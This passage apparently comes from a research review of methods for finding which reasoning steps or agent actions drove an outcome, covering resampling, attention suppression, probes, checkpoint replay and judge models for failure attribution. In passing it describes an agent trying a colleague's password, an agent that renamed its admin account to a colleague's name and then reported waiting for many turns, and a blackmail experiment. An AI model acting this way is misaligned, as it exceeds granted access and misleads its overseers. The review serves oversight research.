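However, none of the five links starts at sentence 13, the proposal to convert to decimal, which resampling had ranked highest. With sentence 13 blocked, the model can still attend to sentence 14, where it agrees to try the approach, and sentence 15, where it begins the conversion, so later predictions may not change much. Suppression measures a sentence's direct effect on later ones, with the text in between held fixed. Resampling also captures the indirect effect, which includes everything the model wrote because it had chosen that plan.

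Macar and colleagues had to resample repeatedly because deleted ideas kept coming back. The same problem limits any method that keeps the text fixed, because the later sentences that express a deleted idea are still there.

### Deleting steps and measuring probabilities

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that deletes steps instead of blocking attention to them. AttriCoT divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units, which in the reasoning are usually paragraphs. It removes one unit at a time and runs the shortened text through the model. For each later unit, it records the average log probability that the model gives to the unit's original tokens.

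For example, deleting one paragraph might lower a later paragraph's average log probability per token from −0.5 to −1.5. The typical probability of each token would fall from 61% to 22%, which suggests that the later paragraph relied on the deleted one.

AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each later unit t:

log probability of t = γₜ + Σ βₛₜ × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if it is deleted)

The coefficient βₛₜ is the importance of unit s for unit t, and γₜ is the model's estimate with every earlier unit deleted. When the method deletes only one unit at a time, the equation fits the data exactly, and each coefficient is the drop in log probability that the deletion caused. Fitting the linear model adds information beyond these drops only in a variant that also deletes pairs of units. That variant doubles the computation and improved the results by less than 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics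 problems.

The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. Suppression scales the same way, and Wei and colleagues used a version of it as their main baseline. Like AttriCoT, their version deletes units, so the two methods differ mainly in what they measure. The baseline uses KL divergence, which covers every token the model might have written, while AttriCoT considers only the tokens it did write.

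Wei and colleagues compared the methods by taking each later unit and deleting the earlier units that a method ranked as most important for it, up to 20% of them. The faster the later unit's log probability fell, the higher the method scored. Across four models, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the baseline on GSM8K and 12% to 21% higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On logic puzzles the two scored almost the same. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much less well. On GSM8K, the best prompt for each model reached 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score. A shortcut that avoided most of the computation by changing the attention weights in a single layer reached 35% to 51%.

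Wei and colleagues call this test a measure of faithfulness to the model's behaviour. The test favours AttriCoT because it scores rankings by the fall in log probability after a deletion, which is the same quantity AttriCoT calculates. The result does show that the effects of deleting single units are a good guide to the effect of deleting several together, which wasn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that the model would have written something different, or reached another answer, without the top-ranked units. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT's rankings with resampling.

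A reviewer who cares only about the outcome could measure just the probability of the final answer. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which is about training models, does this by replacing a stretch of reasoning with a placeholder and measuring how far the log probability of the answer drops. The method needs only 5 to 10 passes per response because it masks whole stretches of text. But the result depends heavily on how much the remaining text reveals about the answer. If sentence 13 of the 66666 trace were masked, sentence 41 would still contain "19 bits", so the answer would probably remain likely and the decision that led to it would look unimportant.

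### How well do the rankings agree?

Bogdan and colleagues compared their three methods on the same 20 traces, using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two methods order the same items.

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampled effect on later sentences | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression effect on later sentences | .19 | .10 to .28 |
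| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

Suppression correlated positively with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, and receiver-head scores did in 18. Suppression agrees best with resampling for nearby sentences. This is expected if suppression measures direct effects, because there is less text between nearby sentences for an indirect effect to pass through. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and the resampled scores are noisy. That seems fair if the correlations are taken as support for the idea that some sentences matter more than others.

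Choosing which sentences to read requires much closer agreement. Suppose a reviewer reads the 10% of sentences with the highest receiver-head scores, hoping to find the 10% with the largest resampled effects. If both scores were normally distributed, the two sets would overlap as follows.

| Correlation between the scores | Share of the top tenth in common |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| .22 | 18% |
| .34 | 24% |
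| .60 | 39% |
| .74 | 50% |

At the measured correlation of .22, the lists would share about 18% of their members, compared with 10% by chance. In a 144-sentence trace, the reviewer would read 14 sentences and find two or three of the 14 with the largest effects, compared with one or two if the sentences were chosen at random.

Noise probably hides some of the agreement, but only severe noise could hide much of it. For the true correlation to be .5, about four-fifths of the variation in the resampled scores would have to be chance, if the receiver-head scores contained no error. The comparison also covers only effects on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues don't report how well receiver-head scores predict a sentence's effect on the final answer, which the reviewer of a failed run would most want to know.

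### Position and unnatural text

Receiver-head scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace. Each token's attention to earlier tokens adds up to 1, so later tokens divide it among more sentences. This lowers the scores of late sentences, which receive attention only from late tokens. But attention also fades with distance, which raises the scores of late sentences because they are fairly close to everything that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. Their only correction was to ignore close neighbours, though their exploratory checks gave no sign that position had produced their findings.

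The problem matters for comparisons between sentence types, because some types cluster in one part of a trace. Self-checks, for example, come mostly in the second half. Shared position effects may also explain some of the agreement among randomly chosen heads and between the two models that Hartman and colleagues compared.

Wei and colleagues found a related problem. When they averaged each unit's influence over everything that followed it, influence seemed to rise steeply near the end of many traces. They attribute this rise to the averaging. Influence fades within a few steps, so an early unit's average includes many distant units that it barely affects, while a late unit's includes few. They switched to an average that gives distant units less weight. A reviewer could also compare each sentence only with others from the same part of the transcript, which matters more as transcripts get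 longer.

Suppression and deletion also give the model text unlike anything it would normally process. If someone deletes a formula but leaves the phrase "Substituting into this formula", the model's predictions may change because the passage no longer makes sense. A large effect could then reflect the damage to the text as much as the importance of the formula.

Two papers describe ways to limit this damage. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, accept a shortened trace only if the model still assigns it a reasonably high probability as a response to the problem. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, leave the response intact and change the prompt. They train a small module inside the model to reproduce the new prompt's effect on the model's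 predictions, then use the module's output to locate the positions that matter. This suits a reviewer who wants to know where a particular instruction or hint influenced a response, which is a narrower question than which steps were pivotal.

### Learning to predict which steps matter

Nikankin and colleagues judge a step's importance by whether it can be deleted. They delete steps from a correct mathematical solution, make the model answer immediately, and keep the deletion if at least four of five answers are still right and the text passes their probability check. To decide which steps to delete first, they calculate how strongly small changes to a step affect the predictions for each later step. This requires one backward pass per step, the same kind of calculation used to train models.

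The procedure left 18% to 31% of the steps in the part of the trace that was enough to reach the answer. Deleting steps in random order, with the same checks, left 22% to 33%. The calculated order did better in nine of ten comparisons, but only by two to four percentage points. If random deletion works nearly as well, many different small sets of steps must be enough to reach the answer, and a trace may have no single list of important steps to find.

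They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise important steps from the model's internal activity. The probes were correct about 80% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full text of the reasoning, scored at most 60%. The test leaves out steps of middling importance, so it is easier than ranking a whole trace. Still, the gap suggests that the model's internal activity contains information about a step's role that is hard to get from the text.

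However, the probes don't find pivotal steps as resampling defines them, because their labels come from forced answers, which favour calculations over plans. In the examples from Nikankin and colleagues, "Let's analyze" is removable, but a line working out the highest power of 5 below 555 is not. Their attempts to sort the important steps by function were inconclusive, so their results don't confirm that planning and backtracking steps matter most.

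Du and colleagues compared resampling with a method that needs less compute. They trained models, called critics, to estimate from the text alone how likely a trace was to reach its final answer after each step. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps in the critics' top 0.5% were consequential, compared with about 2% for randomly chosen steps. Noise in the rollouts limits the highest achievable precision to 61% to 62%. In correct responses, the critics' precision was only 8% to 16%, against a ceiling of 72%. The critics may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those responses is often the sentence that states the answer, which is easy to spot. When the selection was widened to the top 2% of steps, the critics' precision fell to about half the ceiling even for wrong answers.

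### Cost and access

These methods save a great deal of computation. The estimates below are for a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, with each sentence as a step.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | A way to continue a partly written chain of thought | 30 million, generated |
| Attention suppression | The model's weights | 600,000, read |
| AttriCoT | Log probabilities for a given text | 600,000, read |
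| Receiver heads | The model's weights | 4,200, read |

Suppression and AttriCoT process about a fiftieth as many tokens as resampling, but for all three the total grows with the square of the transcript's length. A million-token transcript with turns of 2,500 tokens has 400 turns, so either method would take 400 passes and process 400 million tokens. Receiver heads would need one pass.

Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside reviewers often have neither weights nor log probabilities. They may also lack the original reasoning, because companies commonly release only summaries to make copying harder, as Hartman and colleagues note. If the full text is available, a reviewer could run it through a different model with public weights. Nikankin and colleagues found that probes on one model's activity could predict which steps were important in another model's trace about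 as accurately as probes on the model that wrote it. They tested five fairly small models, only on mathematics problems, and training the probes still required labels from the original model.

Even a weak ranking could help decide where to resample. At a correlation of .22, and again assuming bell curves, a reviewer would need to resample the 35% of sentences with the highest receiver-head scores to catch half of the most influential tenth, compared with 50% if choosing at random. Using the ranking would cut resampling by nearly a third, but a 144-sentence trace would still take around 10 million tokens.

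## Do these methods work on agents that use tools?

To restart a chain of thought, a researcher only has to give the model its own earlier text. Restarting an agent is harder because its actions change things outside the transcript. At turn 11 of the invented sales report run, the agent starts a new program from scratch. To resample that turn, a researcher has to restore every file to its state after turn 10 and let the model choose again. The new commands then have to actually run, because the agent's later steps depend on what they return. Any web page the agent read may have changed since then, and any other agents it was working with also have to go back to the same point.

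Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. At turn 19 of the same run, the agent tries a colleague's password on another computer, so a hundred rollouts from turn 18 could make a hundred login attempts. Emails and payments raise the same problem. Researchers therefore run these rollouts in simulated or sealed-off environments, and a reviewer could do the same only for runs that took place in such an environment or can be copied into one.

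### Saving and restoring a run

Most of the studies follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Save the state just before an action, or rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions from the start.
2. Make copies of that state. In some copies the agent takes its original action, and in others it takes a different one.
3. Let the agent continue in each copy until the task ends.
4. Score the results and compare the two groups.

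Saving an agent's state is fairly quick. In tests with coding agents, *RippleCP* (2026) took an average of 4.4 seconds to save a state and 9.7 seconds to restore it, and a compressed copy took up about 14 megabytes. Saving the state before each of 500 actions would take about 37 minutes and use about 7 gigabytes of storage. The copies include the agent's files and what it had seen so far, but not open tool sessions or running programs, such as a web server the agent had started.

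A restored copy can also differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference came from the environment. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

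A researcher therefore has to check copies against the original run, not just against each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published figures on how often restored states matched for any of the earlier methods they surveyed. The mismatches in their own test never changed the final score, so the effect on average outcomes may be small, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this with a model making the decisions.

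*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for explaining and repairing failed runs, re-executes the later steps of a run where it can and otherwise has a language model predict what would have happened. A reviewer should treat such a prediction as an opinion, because nobody has run those steps to check it.

### How often does a different action matter?

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tested alternatives at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools and talks to a user. They sorted actions into four kinds: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. At each point they copied the state, forced the agent to spend one turn on each kind of action the situation permitted, and then let it continue freely. This produced 3,115 outcomes, which they scored as

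score = success − cost of the interaction − 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without permission.

Influence was spread across many decisions. The choice of action made a difference at 87.4% of the points. Liu and colleagues also compared a policy of taking whichever action turned out best at each point with a policy of always taking the one kind of action that did best overall. The two policies differed at 47.2% of the points, so the first policy's entire gain over the second came from about half the decisions.

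These figures probably overstate how often the choice matters, because each action had only one rollout, which isn't enough to tell a good decision from a lucky run. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. This happened even though they had set the model to always pick its most likely token, which removes most of the randomness from its output.

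Their attempt to use a second environment shows why each copy has to run to the end. To save time, they stopped the runs after a fixed number of turns, but the environment scored any run that had not ended naturally as zero. Handing the task to a human was the one action that ended a run by itself, so only it could score above zero. A small model trained on these results chose the handover in all 6,771 test decisions.

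In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) changed what an agent read instead of what it did. Their agent, built on a small Qwen model, answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For 1,000 questions, they took each document the agent had read, removed it from the search results and reran the rest of the search. They then checked whether the answer got worse, whether the next search found less, and whether the agent needed more turns.

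The median effect on all three measures was zero, but in 36.85% of the 23,322 cases the document helped on balance. One question asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills on global warming. An early document names the governor, Linda Lingle, but doesn't mention a party or the environment. The agent still needs this document because it uses her name in its next search.

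Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also scored each document by how much it helped a model answer the question on its own. This score had almost no correlation with the document's effect on the run (−0.03). The model they used for the comparison was weak and could rarely answer with or without the document, but scores from the search system showed almost no correlation either. A reviewer who skips tool results that look irrelevant could therefore miss the one that redirected the run.

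Some of the measured influence may just be instability, because many documents could alter the result without consistently helping or hurting it. On average, removing a document slightly improved the answer. The answer's score runs from 0 to 1, and the average squared change was about 0.17. Since no change can be larger than 1, at least about 17% of removals must have changed the score.

The shares in both studies are far higher than the 0.5% to 1.8% of reasoning steps that Du and colleagues found consequential. But Du and colleagues counted only sizeable changes measured over many rollouts, whereas these studies count any difference between single runs. The result also depends on what counts as a step. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recorded a decision every 50 milliseconds in browser games, and in 93.2% of those decisions the player left the controls unchanged. The finding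 that a few steps matter most comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, and the studies of tool-using agents have not yet confirmed it.

### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

A restarted agent sometimes succeeds without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a control. They used 62 failed runs of 33 to 152 steps in the simulated back office of an online shop. In each case another model read the whole run and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The score is

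causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that read the run proposed a better email at step 43. With seven of these emails, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Two other models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up an order it had skipped. Three out of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none after the original step. As in the sales report, changing any one of several steps could have rescued the run.

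The control greatly affects the results. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at random steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected tasks that the agent usually failed. *CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If each restart had a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, five replacements would give an irrelevant step a 41% chance of being counted as responsible.

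Changing one step also doesn't rescue every run. The best model in *ReplayRCA* achieved a causal repair of 51 percentage points, and five runs could not be rescued by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this by changing steps in combination and dividing the credit between them. In one test where two steps jointly determined the outcome, the method gave them credit of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step almost none. Shah has so far validated it only on synthetic models with known causes.

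*ReplayRCA* also tests oversight by a supervising model, which watches the run and may replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happens. On the runs that were going to fail, the five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. But the study covers honest mistakes and has no human reviewers. The failed runs averaged about 14,000 tokens, which a person could read in about 45 minutes. No published study appears to have resampled long agent runs to help people find misconduct. Macar and colleagues did resample misconduct in their blackmail experiment, but only within a single piece of reasoning.

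### Guess first, then test

A researcher can save most of the compute by having a judge model propose candidate steps and testing only those. *ToolAnchor* does this for agents that search for text and images. A stronger "teacher" model reads the failed run and picks the round to change. It then writes a new decision using only the information the agent had at that point, so it can't pass on anything from later in the run. The original agent continues from there.

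The repairs worked, but not often. In tests on 100 failed runs of each type, the better teacher roughly doubled the success rate.

| Starting point | Text search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-5's replacement | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's replacement | 9% | 23% |

*ToolAnchor* then collects training examples by giving each proposal three attempts and keeping it if any of them succeeds. About 34% of proposals pass, but luck could account for many of these. A single attempt from the original decision succeeds in 4% of text searches and 11% of image searches, so three attempts would succeed at least once in up to 12% and 30% of them. Another judge model checks whether the replacement contributed to the success, but it rejects only about one in twenty. The choice of round seems to matter, since the teacher's choices recovered more runs than choosing random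 rounds or the first or last error.

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two stages separately. A judge model scored every action in failed runs, along with five alternatives to each from a stronger model. Where the original action scored low and an alternative scored high, the original agent tried the alternative and continued the run to the end. The researchers then trained the agent on the successful alternatives and measured its accuracy on a set of research questions.

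| How they chose replacements | Replacements kept | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model only | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Rollouts only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge model, then rollouts | 671 | 49.5% |

The rollouts were worthwhile because they rejected about five in six of the judge model's choices, and the whole process used only 19% more tokens than scoring every step with the judge model. But if the three counts come from the same runs, the judge model discarded about two-thirds of the replacements that rollouts alone would have confirmed. Li and colleagues could accept that loss because a smaller set of examples trained the agent equally well, but it would be unacceptable for a reviewer who needs to find every important step.

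These methods also look for a change that would make a failed run succeed, and they need an automatic way to check success. A reviewer looking for misconduct would instead have to compare how often the agent misbehaves in each group of runs. For that comparison, the replacements should be actions the agent might have chosen itself, rather than better actions suggested by a stronger model.

Simple rules, such as picking out irreversible actions, may also produce good candidates. In *ReplayRCA*, 90% of the steps that one of the better models chose to correct were irreversible actions, although these made up only about 17 of the roughly 66 steps in a run. This rule probably works unusually well in a simulated shop, where refunds, cancellations and emails largely determine whether the task succeeds.

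### What a 500-action run would cost

Suppose each action takes ten seconds and a researcher wants 100 rollouts from every point in a 500-action run. The average rollout repeats half the run, so the total is

500 × 100 × 250 = 12.5 million actions

which would take one machine about four years. At 2,500 tokens per action, it would also take about 31 billion tokens. Restoring the saved states at the speed *RippleCP* measured would add less than six days.

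Testing only 20 candidates might seem 25 times cheaper, but the saving is only half that. Isolated candidates can't share rollouts with their neighbours, as the steps of a fully resampled run do, so each needs two sets:

20 × 2 × 100 × 250 = 1 million actions.

This assumes the candidates are spread evenly through the run. The last column below uses Du and colleagues' worst-case formula for the smallest change a comparison can reliably detect.

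| Plan | Actions | Time on one machine | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 100 rollouts | 12.5 million | 4 years | 20 points |
| Every action, 16 rollouts | 2 million | 231 days | 50 points |
| 20 candidates, 100 rollouts per set | 1 million | 116 days | 20 points |
| 20 candidates, 16 rollouts per set | 160,000 | 19 days | 50 points |

Rollouts can run in parallel, so a hundred machines would finish the third plan in a little over a day. That is practical for investigating a serious incident but not for routine review of thousands of runs. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests alarms for robots, saves more by starting with four rollouts from each saved state and increasing to 16 only where the result is uncertain. If a quarter of the 20 candidates needed 16, the total would fall to 70,000 actions, or about eight days on one machine.

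The smaller samples make pivotal steps harder to detect when reviewing a single run. Canale and Soulis could use five rollouts because they averaged over 62 runs. Turn 11 of the sales report cuts the chance of success from 50% to 10%. With 16 rollouts in each set, a test would detect a drop that large about three times out of four and would miss most smaller effects.

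## How well can a judge model find where a failed run went wrong?

Replaying a run many times takes too much compute for routine review, so most researchers who study failed runs have a judge model read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure. This task, called failure attribution, usually means finding the decisive error step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. If the run involved several agents, the judge also identifies the agent responsible.

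*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines the correction hypothetically. Everything before the mistake stays the same, and everything after it changes "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in the run the decisive error, even if the agent soon repaired it, because fixing any mistake leads to success if every later step becomes correct. Annotators avoid this by choosing the mistake they consider most serious.

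### The Who&When benchmark

The same paper introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later studies use. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions, often by browsing the web. Each step is one agent's turn. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled the team, and none of these runs is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people. These runs average 52 steps, and the longest has 130.

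Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or just under half an hour per run. They initially marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

The paper tested three ways of using a judge model:

- **Everything at once.** The judge reads the whole transcript and names a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Repeated halving.** The judge decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step remains.

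A judge that repeatedly chooses which half of a transcript contains the error needs only seven judgements to narrow 128 steps to one. But one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error, and the judge never returns to it. If each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of finding the step is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To find it 90% of the time, the judge would need each judgement to have about a 98.5% chance of being right.

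A judge that reads step by step is instead vulnerable to false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it has only a 37% chance of reaching a first mistake at step 50 without a false alarm.

The original results, from 2025, were poor. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-4o named the exact step that was labelled. Each figure is an average of two experiments, one in which GPT-4o also received the right answer to the question and one in which it didn't.

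| Method | Tokens per long run | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Everything at once | 17,000 | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 88,000 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 35,000 | 20.3% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, reading everything at once was worse than guessing at finding the step, although it identified the responsible agent slightly more than half the time. Newer models do better with the same three methods, and halving has improved the most. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with three recent models. Halving found the labelled step in 31% to 38% of all 184 runs, about twice its original rate, while reading everything at once still found only 15% to 18%.

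### Tracing what became of each error

A judge model must do more than recognise a mistake, because failed runs usually contain several. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, an average of 7.6 per run. Only one error per run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained uncorrected but did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

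TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues built, therefore follows each error through the rest of the run:

1. The judge looks for errors at each step. It must quote both the mistaken statement and whatever it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result.
2. It groups errors that contradict the same thing, so that a mistake repeated in five steps counts once.
3. For each group, it decides whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error left a lasting mark on the run.
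4. It chooses the decisive step from the errors that did leave a mark.

An error that the agent corrected can still count if the recovery took more than half the run. When Qi and colleagues removed the third stage, accuracy on long coding runs fell from 24% to 16%, about the same as the 17% scored by a judge given just the whole transcript. In these tests, a list of errors helped the judge only when it came with information about what happened after each error.

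*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first gives the judge only the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. From these, the judge describes what a sound solution would require and where mistakes are likely. It hasn't yet read the agents' reasoning, so a plausible but mistaken argument can't influence this description. It then summarises the run at three levels of detail and marks the steps that depart from the description.

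Next, the judge labels the relation between each pair of marked steps. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. These labels let FALAT set aside steps that only passed an error on and errors that had no lasting effect. For each of the three strongest remaining candidates, the judge considers whether fixing that step would have made the run succeed. Finally, it compares the top candidate with the two steps on either side. The judge only predicts the effect of a fix, whereas experiments that branch from saved states test it.

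Without the initial expectation, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on the short runs but did not fall on the long ones. The summaries helped more, adding 10 points on the short runs and 5 on the long ones.

DeFA, the method in Deng and colleagues' paper, maps which steps used information from which others. It picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and has the judge choose among the steps on those paths. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table lists in tenth place. Step 19 gave the answer as five films, when the right answer was six. DeFA correctly chose step 16.

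The links between steps seem to account for much of DeFA's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues gave the judge the same candidate steps without the links, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83% of runs, so the judge's errors came more often from choosing the wrong candidate than from a list that lacked the right one. A reviewer might therefore do better with the whole list than with the judge's final choice, if the list is short.

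### Finding the step without labelled examples

Labeling individual steps is expensive, but it is often easy to tell that a run failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without such labels. A model with public weights turns each step of the runs into a list of numbers. SOAP finds the main patterns of variation in these lists and selects a range of those patterns. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so ordinary steps tend to fit the patterns well and mistakes tend to fit them poorly. Each step gets a score S that is higher when the fit is worse.

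These scores tend to point too late in the run. After an early mistake, the agent may produce error messages and failed retries that look stranger than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination, and correct for it with

revised score = S + γB

where B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention each of them pays to the step in question. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose a wrong click scores 3 and a failed retry scores 4, and only the retry attends much to the click. If γ is 0.6, the click's revised score is 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4. If the steps after the retry score only 1, the retry's revised score is 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so the click now ranks first.

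The correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short Who&When runs, but only from 33% to 34% on the long ones, where mistakes have more time to spread. SOAP also isn't completely label-free, since Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels for a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the range of patterns.

Other researchers have also used a model's internal activity or probabilities to look for the step where a run went wrong. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models, using labelled steps. With its best prompt, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters identified the right step in 14% of short runs, while a classifier trained on its activity identified it in 48%. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*,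 needed no labels for this task. They compared the probability a model gave each step before and after reinforcement learning, and chose the step whose probability had risen least or fallen most. On the long runs, this did about as well as a model trained specifically for failure attribution.

### How accurate are the best methods?

The table compares exact accuracy on Who&When in 2026. The last column averages the two sets, weighted by their full sizes of 126 and 58 runs. The rows for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Zheng and colleagues, who simply prompted those models to find the step.

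| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |
| Simple prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| Simple prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 22.4% | 40.2% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |

With a different model, DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT reached 29.1% on the long runs but only 38.0% on the short ones.

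We can't tell from the table which method is best, because the methods were tested with different models and some of the test sets are tiny. The 39.3% for Opus 4.8 is 11 of 28 runs, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The long runs in that study also averaged only 29 steps, which may have made them easier. Still, the simple prompts are competitive with methods that make many calls to weaker models. Measuring how much DeFA adds to a frontier model would be useful.

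Results also depend on where the errors come from. In Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, researchers insert errors deliberately, so they know where each one is. DeFA found 80% of the errors in 300 of these runs, and a judge that read the whole transcript at once found about 70%. Inserted errors may be easier to find because they stand out from the agent's own work. The original benchmark is probably a better guide for reviewers, who deal with errors that agents make themselves.

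A judge model's accuracy falls steeply as runs get longer. DeFA found the labelled step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17% (5 of 29) of those with 33 to 130. Its overall result implies about 62% for runs of up to ten steps. TrajDebug found the step in 53% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 24% of coding runs, which averaged 120. A random guess would succeed in only about 1% of runs that long, so 24% is well above chance, but a reviewer who relied on the result would still start in the wrong place about three times out of four.

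Even these runs are short compared with the transcripts that need triage. A long Who&When run is about 17,000 tokens, which a person can read in less than an hour. METR's investigators had transcripts of millions of tokens, and nobody has shown that these methods work at that length.

A reviewer doesn't always need the exact step. On the long runs, FALAT's best result within five steps of the label was 53%, so a reviewer who read the predicted step and the five on either side would find the labelled step about half the time. A random guess would come that close in about 20% of runs of average length. But GPT-4o scored 43% in 2025 by reading the whole transcript at once, so progress on this looser measure has been modest. A looser measure is not very informative on the short runs, because a random guess in a ten-step run has a 58% chance of landing within three steps of the label.

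More accurate attribution may also matter less for repair than for review. Qi and colleagues gave an agent a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try the task again. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with diagnoses from TrajDebug, and to 87.3% with diagnoses from a simple prompt. Part of each gain probably came from having a second attempt.

### Is the labelled step the right one to read?

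*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. A reader who started at the end would see only an agent waiting for a reply, and even the misdirected message would look strange without the earlier renaming.

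To study how errors enter and spread, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 other failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This criterion excludes mistakes the agents repaired but includes wrong assumptions that did no visible damage until later. In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically came two-thirds of the run later.

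Claude's choice matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. When it was later, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents then fixed, and a different error caused the failure.

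A reviewer who reads only the labelled step would therefore often see the error being used but not where it came from, and might fix the wrong thing. If a planning agent assumes the wrong year and a search agent then looks up that year, changing the search agent won't help. Reading the three preceding steps as well would cover the origin in at least 59 of the 88 runs, by Claude's account. But the reviewer would first need to know which step the human labelled, and the best judge methods find that step only about half the time.

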